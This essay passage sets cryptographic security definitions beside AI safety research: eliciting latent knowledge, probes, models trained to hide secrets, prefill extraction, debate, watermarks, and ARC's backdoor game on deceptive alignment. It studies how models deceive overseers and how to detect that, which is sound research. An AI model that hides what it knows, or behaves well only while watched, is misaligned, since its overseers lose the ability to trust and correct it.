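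The main fault concerned provers that convince the verifier only some of the time. Feige, Fiat and Shamir provided a separate extractor for each level of success: one for provers that succeed with probability above 1/n, another for those above 1/n², and so on. But a single prover might succeed with probability 1/n on some inputs, 1/n² on others, and 1/n³ on others, with no limit on the exponent. No single extractor covers all of these inputs, yet the probabilities aren't negligible, so a security proof has to account for them.

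This matters when a proof of knowledge is one step in a larger protocol. Suppose Alice sends Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he first convinces her that he already knows it. Her message should tell him nothing new. Proving this requires a simulator that produces the solution whenever Bob succeeds, which it does by running the extractor on Bob. Without an extractor that works for every input, the proof fails. Designers had already relied on this kind of step to claim that an interactive encryption scheme resisted chosen-ciphertext attacks. Bellare and Goldreich thought the scheme was secure but said its designers had "hand-waved" the argument.

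Feige and Shamir had repaired this fault in 1990 without pointing out the change, and few people noticed. Bellare and Goldreich went further by giving their extractor only the public input and the ability to run the prover. The 1988 extractor had received the prover's private input, which might contain the secret itself. They excluded this input because the definition should capture the knowledge that a prover demonstrates. They also removed the limit on the prover's computing power.

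Their definition starts with a relation R between public inputs and secrets. In the example, R relates the public input 13 to the secret 7. A verifier V is a knowledge verifier for R with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions.

- **Non-triviality.** Some prover always convinces V on every input x that has a secret.
- **Validity.** There are a constant c and a single extractor K that work for every prover P and every such x. If P convinces V with probability p(x) greater than κ(x), then K, given x and the ability to run P, outputs a secret for x in an average number of steps of at most

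|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of x.

The knowledge error is the probability with which a prover might succeed without knowing anything. In the small version of Schnorr's protocol it is 1/11, because a cheating prover can guess the challenge in advance and work backwards to a commitment. A prover that succeeds half the time exceeds this error by 0.41, while one that succeeds a tenth of the time exceeds it by only 0.009, so the definition allows the extractor about 45 times as long with the second. Earlier definitions applied only to many rounds together, not to a single round like this one. Bellare and Goldreich proved that repeating a protocol sequentially multiplies the errors, apart from a small factor, so six runs of the small version reduce the error to about one in 1.8 million.

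They dropped the familiar requirement that the verifier reject false statements. When someone logs in to a computer as Alice with Schnorr's protocol, the computer needs to check whether that person knows which power of 2 equals 13 modulo 23. Nobody doubts that such a power exists.

Even this definition needed later work. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich replaced the limit on the extractor's average running time with a strict limit. In *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich found that it can matter whether the definition covers provers that flip coins or only those that don't, and removed the difference for all natural cases.

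### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a similar problem for AI. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then looks for plans whose predicted footage people approve of. One such plan might let the diamond disappear and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way contain the information that someone will tamper with the camera, but people can't tell this from the footage.

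ARC wants to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" from whatever the predictor has computed. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training.

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms.
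- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues look for better methods by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely. Three rounds went as follows.

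1. The builder has people operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results themselves, since they know what they did. The breaker replies that a reporter could pass by reasoning as well as anyone can with human concepts. It would still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody has discovered.
2. The builder adds AI assistants that help people learn the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a predictor may be a much cheaper way to acquire such facts than doing science, so the assistants could need far more computing power than the system they check. ARC wants a solution that costs little extra.
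3. The builder has people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. The breaker replies that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls this matching of an AI's model of the world to a human's the core difficulty. ARC later held a contest for new proposals. One proposal, described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that picks any story that fits the footage, using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

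The game assumes the worst case, as a cryptographic definition does, and it ruled out several plausible ideas without anyone having to build them. But its winning condition is much less precise than a cryptographic one. The breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it *knows* the answer is wrong. The last requirement relies on the word "knows", which an extractor was supposed to define. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by using only clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

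### Probing for truth

A method that uses no human labels can't learn to copy human labellers. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each question, the method writes one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. A small program called a probe reads the model's activations for each statement and outputs a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the yes version and p⁻ for the no version. Training adjusts the probe to make

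(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible on average. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.05, a pair of 0.5s costs 0.25, and a pair of 0.9s costs 1.45.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) objected that many things besides truth have the structure this formula rewards. A probe can rely on any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question does, the probe outputs 1 for the yes version and 0 for the no version, and if it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. This probe has zero loss, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true. In practice, training tends to find whichever such feature stands out most in the activations, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*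 (2024) notes that the original method assumed this would be knowledge. The human simulator also passes, because negating a statement flips whether a person would believe it.

### Models trained to keep secrets

More recent experiments plant the correct answer in the model, so researchers can recognise it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it.

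- A "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A second model answers as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.
- A third follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding, without revealing what it says.

The researchers first tested whether the models used their secrets. For example, they told the Taboo model to give hints about any word it liked and checked whether it chose its secret word. All three models did about as well as models that had the secret in their prompt. A smaller AI model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from the output of an extraction technique.

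In the most successful techniques, the experimenter wrote the start of the model's reply. If the reply begins "My secret is:", the model tends to complete the sentence. These techniques succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on gender and the encoded instruction, but mostly failed on the Taboo word. Tools that read activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

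In an earlier draft of the study, those tools looked better than they were because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides the models' secrets, which left unusually obvious traces. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Their oracle needed only one question, whereas earlier tools needed a pipeline built for each task. It named the Taboo word only 21 percent of the time, but the best earlier tool that reads activations named it 4 percent of the time. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the earlier tool scored 52 percent.

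Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle can do worse if it trains on the particular model it will have to read. With Taboo models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it, so an auditor who relied on such an oracle could easily conclude that the model knew nothing. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secrets. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor comes with a proof that it works on every prover that beats the knowledge error, and nobody has a comparable proof for any of these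 tools.

Planted secrets may also be easier or harder to extract than ones a model acquires in ordinary training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers, checking each fact with another model. The smaller of their two main models gave 26 percent of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73 percent. Those examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have had them already.

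It is less clear that the model believed them. Another successful technique has the model continue a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" answers first and an "Unbiased AI" answers next. The continuation shows that the model can produce the facts, but the model might only be predicting what such a character would say. Different ways of asking also gave conflicting results. The smaller model judged the accuracy of its own answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented them as someone else's. But when they asked it directly whether it had just said something inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

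### The missing check

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy the model, rewind it to any point and run it again, and read every number it computes. This is more access than Bellare and Goldreich's extractor has, so lack of access isn't an obstacle to applying the cryptographic definition to AI. Writing the start of a model's reply and having the model continue from there is already a kind of rewinding.

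The difficulty is checking the answer after extraction. Someone who extracts a 7 from Schnorr's prover can compute 2⁷ mod 23 and see that it is 13. A few things that an AI model might know can also be checked. If it knows an input that crashes a program, anybody can run the program on that input. In the experiments with planted secrets, the researchers had the answer from the start. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) also uses words planted in 20 copies of a model to test how far one can trust an oracle's confidence. Nobody has an answer to compare with for "the model believes that the diamond is gone". Bellare and Goldreich's definition covers even secrets that might take an astronomical time to verify, but it means nothing until someone specifies the relation R, and nobody has done that for beliefs.

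R has to refer to what the model believes rather than to what is true. If it referred to truth, a model that had absorbed a false account of Tiananmen and repeated it would count as hiding something, and a model that said something true while "believing" the opposite would pass. Definitions of lying need this distinction between truth and belief.

Another mismatch is that, under the formal definition, every machine "knows" anything that is easy to compute, because the extractor can compute it alone. In practice, Schnorr's protocol uses numbers so large that an extractor couldn't find the exponent by itself, so the exponent must have come from the prover. With a modulus of 23, the extractor could ignore the prover and try all eleven exponents. Most facts about the world are easy for an extractor that is itself a language model, so experimenters need controls to rule out the possibility that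 the extractor supplied the answer itself. Cywiński and colleagues, for instance, gave their auditor the same kind of readings from a model without the secret and found that these readings almost never helped.

One could try to adapt the definition by replacing "convinces the verifier" with "does better at a task than is possible without the information". For the gender models, let p be the share of gender-dependent questions a model gets right, and let κ be one half, the score for guessing. A model would count as knowing the user's gender if p is above κ, and a good extractor would have to recover the gender from every such model, in time proportional to 1/(p − κ). This definition has a syntax, a game and a number. The researchers' check that the models used their secrets is close to it.

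But a model could score well by memorising hundreds of separate pieces of advice, without any internal feature representing that the user is a woman. The extractor could still infer the gender from the advice. A cryptographer would call that knowledge, because a machine knows whatever an efficient algorithm can compute by running it. By the same standard, a model that can recite both the official and the true account of Tiananmen knows both. But the owner of the diamond needs to find out which of two contradictory accounts the predictor uses to predict what the camera will show.

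Researchers could look for that by altering the activations that seem to encode "the diamond is gone" and checking whether the predicted footage changes to match. The result would be evidence about what the predictor relies on, but someone would still have to decide which changes in the footage count as a match. If the tampering used physics that no human understands, nobody would know which changes to expect.

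## Definitions revised for quantum attackers

Most of the definitions so far limit the adversary to efficient algorithms, and cryptographers long took that to mean algorithms for ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and find discrete logarithms, such as the exponent x in gˣ mod p. Nobody has built a machine large enough to break the keys in use, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

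A quantum computer's memory can hold a superposition, a combination of many strings, each with its own weight. Measuring the memory gives one of the strings at random and destroys the superposition. Quantum algorithms are useful because they can make the weights of unwanted strings cancel before the measurement.

In *Classical Encryption and Authentication under Quantum Attacks*, Velema (2013) distinguished two kinds of attacker. An attacker with ordinary access has a quantum computer but exchanges only ordinary messages with the systems it attacks. An attacker with superposition access can also exchange superpositions with them.

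### Ordinary access and the new standards

Most games, including IND-CCA2, keep their wording when a quantum attacker can make only classical queries. But "efficient" attacks now include quantum ones, so a scheme fails if its security depends on factoring or discrete logarithms being hard, as it does for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, RSA-OAEP and Cramer–Shoup.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) keeps the security definition but changes the assumption to the hardness of a version of the learning with errors problem. It specifies ML-KEM, in which Bob uses Alice's public key to produce a random shared key and a ciphertext from which only Alice can recover that key.

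Slightly wrong equations can encrypt a bit. If the private key is a = 3 and b = 5, with arithmetic modulo 23, then 4a + 7b = 47, which leaves remainder 1. The equation 4a + 7b = 2 is nearly right and stands for 0, while 4a + 7b = 13 is far off and stands for 1. Only someone who knows a and b can easily tell which is which. The key's owner publishes many nearly right equations, and senders combine these to make new ones.

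CRYSTALS (2021), the project that designed the scheme, called it IND-CCA2-secure. NIST's overview says more cautiously that ML-KEM is "believed to satisfy" the definition, citing a proof in a heuristic model and strength estimates based on known attacks. The encryption scheme inside ML-KEM does not meet IND-CCA2 by itself, so NIST forbids using it alone. The small errors can also add up and give Alice the wrong key, so correctness is now probabilistic. For the smallest version, the chance of failure is about 2⁻¹³⁹.

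NIST published two signature standards alongside ML-KEM in August 2024. In 2025 it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*). In May 2026 it moved nine more signature schemes into a round of evaluation that Smith expected to last about two years (*NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*, 2026). Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* reported in mid-2026 that most of the traffic the company handles already used ML-KEM.

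NIST's final transition report followed in October 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* says NIST will discourage the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The report also permits hybrids of old and new methods, although NIST warned in its 2024 standard that a combination containing ML-KEM might not meet IND-CCA2. Symmetric encryption needs less change because the best general quantum attack, Grover's search, only reduces the number of steps to the square root of the number of keys, and longer keys can make up for that.

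### Encryption under superposition queries

*Superposition Attacks on Cryptographic Protocols* (Damgård, Funder et al., 2011) introduced a model in which the adversary asks several ordinary questions in superposition. The paper applied this model to secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any t shares reveal nothing about it. If an attacker can request shares in superposition, this guarantee holds only for t/2 shares.

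Superposition queries also undermine the CCA2 rule that the adversary may not ask for the decryption of the target ciphertext. A single query can contain every ciphertext of a given length, including the target with a tiny weight, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the adversary has broken the rule. The game can't measure the query to find out, because measuring would reduce it to a single ciphertext.

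In 2013 Dan Boneh and Mark Zhandry found a partial solution. Their adversary can request encryptions and decryptions in superposition, but the two messages it submits for the challenge must be ordinary strings. The challenge ciphertext is then an ordinary string too, so the game can enforce the ban on decrypting it by rejecting the part of a query that equals it and decrypting the rest.

The definition restricts the challenge to classical messages because superpositions would let the adversary win trivially. Suppose the adversary submits a superposition of all eight 3-bit messages as m₀ and the message 000 as m₁, and gets its messages back along with the ciphertext. If the game encrypted m₀, each message in the superposition is linked to its own ciphertext. If it encrypted m₁, they all share one ciphertext and the superposition is undisturbed. A standard quantum operation turns the undisturbed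 superposition into 000, but turns the linked one into 000 only one time in eight. The adversary's advantage is 7/8 against any scheme, since different messages must have different ciphertexts.

In *Concrete Security Against Adversaries with Quantum Superposition Access to Encryption and Decryption*, Mossayebi and Schack (2016) proposed a game that allows superpositions throughout. The game encrypts either the submitted message or the result of applying a random permutation to it. In both cases, different messages get different ciphertexts, so this attack no longer works. For ordinary queries, the new definition is equivalent to the standard ones.

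### Forged tags

To win the MAC game, the adversary has to produce a valid tag for a message it has not queried. A single superposition query can include every possible message, which leaves no new message to tag. Boneh and Zhandry therefore changed the winning condition so that an adversary that makes q queries wins if it outputs valid tags for q + 1 different messages. They required q + 1 because the adversary could get q tagged messages just by measuring the reply to each query.

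*New security notions and feasibility results for authentication of quantum data* (2016) argues that counting an adversary's signed messages ignores how they relate to what the game signed. An adversary might receive one superposition of signed messages and alter it so that a measurement is likely to give the message it wants. The adversary still gets only one signed message, so a definition based on counting doesn't treat this as an attack.

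Several widely used schemes fail even the counting definition, as Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016), in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding*, showed. One is CBC-MAC, which encrypts the first block, XORs the result with the next block, encrypts again, and so on. For a two-block message (a, x), the tag depends only on x ⊕ E(a), where E is the blockcipher. Take two different first blocks, a₀ and a₁, and let

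s = E(a₀) ⊕ E(a₁).

The messages (a₀, x) and (a₁, x ⊕ s) always have the same tag, so anyone who knows s can request a tag for one and attach it to the other.

With 128-bit blocks, an ordinary attacker needs about 2⁶⁴ requests to find s by waiting for two tags to match. A quantum attacker can use Daniel Simon's algorithm instead.

1. The attacker submits a superposition of all messages that begin with a₀ or a₁.
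2. It measures the tag, which leaves a superposition of the two messages that share that tag.
3. A further operation and measurement give a random equation about the bits of s.

If s had three bits, the attacker might learn from two rounds that the last bit is 0 and the first two bits are equal. Since s can't be zero, it must be 110. A few hundred rounds are enough to find a 128-bit s. If the attacker uses 400 queries to find s, it can then make 401 ordinary queries and get two valid messages from each. That gives it 802 valid messages from 801 queries, which is more than the definition allows.

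Similar attacks work on GCM, OCB and several entries in the CAESAR competition. All of these schemes had security proofs, which remain valid for ordinary queries. For GCM, Kaplan and colleagues also had to address the rule against repeating nonces, which has no clear meaning when a nonce is in superposition. They used a game that picks nonces at random, and the attack still worked because the hidden value doesn't depend on the nonce. Longer keys don't prevent these attacks. Santoli and Schaffner independently found a related forgery against CBC-MAC, described in *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (2016).

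One objection is that nobody can send superposition queries to a real system. A bank's server is an ordinary computer that reads an incoming message as a definite string of bits, which effectively measures it. An attacker who sent a superposition of messages would get the tag of one random message.

Kaplan and colleagues reply that once quantum hardware is common, ensuring that every device measures its inputs will take careful engineering, and attackers have already exploited faulty equipment in quantum key distribution. An attacker who gets an obfuscated program for computing tags could also run it on a quantum computer. In another proposed scenario, a thief freezes a smart card until it behaves quantum-mechanically. *Dispelling Myths on Superposition Attacks* (2020) notes that a scheme resistant to superposition attacks also resists ordinary ones.

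These replies are good reasons to prefer a superposition-resistant scheme when it adds little overhead, but weak reasons to stop using GCM on ordinary servers, because they apply only if the defender uses quantum hardware or the attacker holds the device or program. NIST's transition report likewise doesn't require replacing approved symmetric methods that have at least 128 bits of classical security.

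### Proofs that rewind the adversary

Some proofs fail even when the attacker has only ordinary access. The extractor for Schnorr's protocol rewinds the prover and gives it a second challenge. But no one can copy an unknown quantum state, so the extractor can't save a quantum prover's state and return to it. Measuring the prover's first answer may also disturb the state so much that the prover can't answer the second challenge.

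In 2009 John Watrous published a method of quantum rewinding that works for many zero-knowledge proofs. In the proof about squares, the simulator guesses the verifier's bit correctly half the time, whatever state the verifier is in. Checking the guess therefore reveals nothing about that state, and the simulator can undo a failed attempt. The method doesn't help an extractor, which needs the prover's actual answer.

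In 2012, Dominique Unruh found a method for extractors that works only when each challenge has only one acceptable answer. In that case, learning the answer disturbs the prover little more than learning that it is acceptable. Schnorr's protocol meets this condition, but the proof about squares doesn't, because its verifier accepts any of four square roots.

*Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh, 2014) describes an attack that is possible without the condition. The cheating prover has a superposition of all the acceptable conversations that begin with a given commitment. When the challenge arrives, the prover uses a form of Grover's search to find a conversation containing that challenge, and measures the answer. The answer convinces the verifier, but the measurement destroys the superposition, so nobody can get a second answer and compute the secret from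 the two.

The attack also works on a proof system by Marc Fischlin whose security proof doesn't use rewinding. The attack relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that produces and checks the required superpositions, so it doesn't show that any protocol in use is insecure. It rules out security proofs that would still hold if such a device existed, and Watrous's and Unruh's methods both produce proofs of that kind.

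### Commitments that don't bind

Under the usual definition, a commitment is binding if no efficient adversary can open it to two different values. Ambainis and colleagues built a commitment, again with an oracle, that meets this definition even though a quantum sender can open it to any value it chooses. The scheme counts as binding because the sender can never produce two openings at once. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder could commit, wait for a rival to reveal a bid of 500, and then open its own commitment as 501.

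A classical bidder who could choose what a committed bid opens to after hearing a rival's bid would break the definition, because one could rewind the bidder, announce a different rival bid and collect a second opening. The definition had protected auctions only because classical bidders can always be rewound.

Unruh's replacement, collapse-binding, tests whether the adversary notices a measurement.

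1. The adversary sends an ordinary commitment and a superposition of messages with valid openings.
2. The game either measures the message or leaves it alone, then returns everything.
3. The adversary guesses whether the game made the measurement.

If the superposition contains only one message, the measurement changes nothing. A scheme is collapse-binding if no efficient adversary can detect the measurement with more than negligible advantage. The cheating bidder could detect the measurement, because the bidder could no longer choose its bid afterward.

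*Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (2017) shows that a publicly checkable commitment that meets the old definition but not the new one could be used to build quantum money. Quantum money consists of banknotes that anyone can verify but nobody can copy.

A stronger version of the game measures the opening as well as the message. *A Black-Box Approach to Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (2020) notes that some commitments fail this version even though they fix the message against unlimited computing power. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (2021) adds that a scheme loses the stronger property if its openings contain one extra bit that the receiver ignores. Useless bits had caused the same problem for CCA2. The paper also proves that the original version is enough for several proofs that had seemed to need the stronger one.

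### Which definitions survived

Some protocols are secure with an ordinary random oracle but not against quantum attackers. Until recently, the known examples were artificial. Bartusek and Januzelli (2026), in *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction*, found natural ones. One is OEKE, a family of protocols that let two people who share a password agree on a key. A variant of OEKE is being considered as an internet standard.

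OEKE protocols are universally composable when the attacker queries the random oracle one input at a time. The proof needs a simulator that extracts the attacker's password guess from its hash queries. Bartusek and Januzelli explain the problem with a simpler commitment, which uses a pseudorandom generator G and a hash function H. To commit to 0, Alice picks a seed r and a random string t₁, and sends t₁ together with

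t₀ = G(r) ⊕ H(t₁).

To commit to 1, she swaps the roles of t₀ and t₁. She has to hash one string before she can compute the other, so the order of her queries reveals the bit.

A hash function is public, so a quantum attacker can compute it on a superposition of inputs even if it can communicate with other people only classically. It can then prepare both commitments at once, and its queries have no definite order. Bartusek and Januzelli proved that no other extractor works either, so OEKE isn't universally composable against quantum attackers, although the designers of one version had conjectured that theirs was.

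The commitment is still collapse-binding, and one form of OEKE still meets a game-based definition for a single session. If the password is chosen uniformly from 1,024 words, an attacker who takes part in the protocol can tell the key from a random one with advantage of at most about 1/1,024, the same as from one guess at the password. Bartusek and Januzelli don't know of any practical harm from losing universal composability.

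Games such as IND-CCA2 still work against quantum adversaries that make only classical queries, because they judge the adversary by its messages and final guess, not by how it works internally. Rules about the adversary's past queries, such as whether it has requested decryption of the target ciphertext, already obtained a signature on a message or repeated a nonce, break down when it can query in superposition. Universal composability still makes sense as a definition, but many proofs rely on a simulator that can record the adversary's queries, and a quantum adversary may leave no usable record. The old definition of binding can still be applied word for word, but it lost its value because its users had relied on a consequence that held only for adversaries that could be rewound.

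## AI safety properties already defined in the cryptographic way

Several properties that people want from AI systems already have definitions with a syntax, an adversary and a winning condition. These properties are narrower than corrigibility or honesty, and most of their definitions adapt an existing cryptographic tool.

### Models that prove their answers

A model that scores 99 percent on a medical benchmark may still be wrong about one patient's file, so that patient can't tell from the score whether to trust the answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that a model should prove each answer to a verifier V, a simple program that people have analysed by hand.

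The model receives an input x and outputs an answer y. It then responds to V's questions for a fixed number of rounds, and V accepts or rejects. V must meet two conditions.

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover always gets V to accept the correct answer, whatever the input.
- **Soundness.** If y is wrong, no prover gets V to accept it with probability above a small number s, however much computing power the prover has.

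Neither condition involves the trained model, which is measured separately by its verifiability, the probability that V accepts its answer when x comes from a given distribution of inputs. A model with verifiability β gives correct answers with probability at least β − s. Soundness holds for every input, but verifiability is an average over inputs, because nobody can expect a trained network to succeed every time.

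Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors, using a small network and numbers up to 10,000. For 21 and 15 the answer is 3, and the proof is the pair −2 and 3, because

−2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3.

A verifier can check this sum and check that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 also divides the sum, so none is larger than 3. No pair proves the wrong answer 1, because every such sum is a multiple of 3.

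An ordinary network that gave no proofs was right 99.8 percent of the time. A network trained on examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8 percent of the time but proved its answer only 60.3 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning, with V's acceptance as the reward, slowly raised that to 78.3 percent. Networks trained on proofs that included intermediate steps of the calculation did best, proving their answers 96.0 percent of the time. They also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they weren't only copying the procedure.

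The definition deals with wrong answers that look right, but only for tasks that have a verifier, and nobody has one for medical diagnosis. One could use a language model as the verifier, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that soundness and completeness then no longer follow automatically. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, such a verifier's accuracy was close to chance.

Researchers have already had to revise a related definition. In 2024, a model counted as "checkable" only if it was also right about every problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) argues that a model can make mistakes and still give sound, checkable proofs when it is right. The new version separates correctness from checkability: one model chooses the answer, and another only has to argue for it.

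### Debate

Some claims are too large for a judge to check, even when given a proof. Suppose an AI system claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves. A judge can't examine every line of play, but two AI debaters can play out a single line, one as White and the other as Black, and the judge need only check the final position. If the claim is true, White can win whatever Black does; otherwise, Black has a defence.

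Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the formal condition that the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

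However, a winning strategy may take far too much computing power to find. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call a proof system doubly efficient if verifying the proof takes less computation than computing the answer, and producing the proof takes only a little more. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate protocols with this aim, in which the judge inspects only a small part of a large computation.

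Efficient debaters have a further problem, called obfuscated arguments. Suppose debater A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. If the number is really the product of two large primes, exactly one of those 100 statements is false. Debater B can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but can't find the false statement without factoring the number. If B has to challenge one statement, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. If B could instead win just by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, a dishonest B could defeat true arguments.

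*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes B's task to estimating the probability that each statement is true, and B can answer 99 percent for all 100. A can't tell which statement is false either, so A can't show which of B's estimates is badly wrong. If A splits the statements again to hide the mistake at a deeper level, B's probability is off by at most 1/q² in the paper's analysis, where q is the number of parts at each step. For q = 100, that is one in 10,000.

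This works for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers the same problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee, based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. Of the AI definitions discussed here, debate has developed most like a cryptographic definition, because researchers revised the protocol and its guarantee after a counterexample exposed a weakness.

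Debate addresses the worry that a capable system will convince a weaker judge of a false claim. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the part of the argument left for it to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical proof theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people don't do.

The guarantee also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still convey other information that affects the judge. For example, a debater could correctly defend the safety of a bridge while choosing facts that turn the judge against a rival builder. There is also little experience with such oversight protocols outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports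 no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Undetectable watermarks

A watermark lets a developer recognise text that its model wrote, for example when a student submits it as their own essay. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined undetectable watermarks in 2023. In their definition, one algorithm creates a secret key, a second uses the key to generate text, and a third uses the key to decide whether a text carries the watermark.

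The adversary sends prompts to either the ordinary model or the watermarked one and has to work out which, as in the game for pseudorandom generators. If its advantage is negligible, the watermark can't make the text worse in any way an efficient reader would notice. The detector must also almost never flag text written without the key, and must flag watermarked text that contains enough randomness.

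The last condition is necessary because the watermark replaces the random numbers a model uses to choose its words. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan note that watermarking schemes follow from strong pseudorandom functions. In a simplified version, the model writes bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It computes a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding text, and writes 1 if u is below one half. The detector recomputes each u and sums −ln u for every 1 and −ln(1 − u) for every 0.

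For 100 bits of unrelated text, the total is 100, give or take 10. For watermarked text, it is about 169. But if the model gives one value of each bit a probability of 1, u has no effect on the output, and the total is again about 100. A one-word answer to a question about the capital of France therefore can't be watermarked.

Undetectability doesn't prevent removal. Later work proved that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark while preserving the quality of the text. The definition also doesn't cover whether the text is true or harmful.

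### ARC's backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger and almost normally otherwise. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses backdoors to study the worry that an AI system might behave well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system's trigger would be signs that it had left training.

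Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will find. ARC therefore defines a game in which the defender checks whether a particular input triggers the backdoor when the model receives it. The models in this game are functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class F.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
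3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would pick any two functions that disagree on some input. Nothing would show which one was the original, so the defender could only guess.

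ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn a function from F. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

The winning defender trains several new functions on random inputs to imitate the one it received. It then takes their majority vote on the given input and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the received function. Suppose f* differs from f on one input in a million, and 10,000 examples are enough for learning. A training set then has only about a 1 percent chance of containing an altered answer, so training usually produces an imitation of f even when the examples come from f*.

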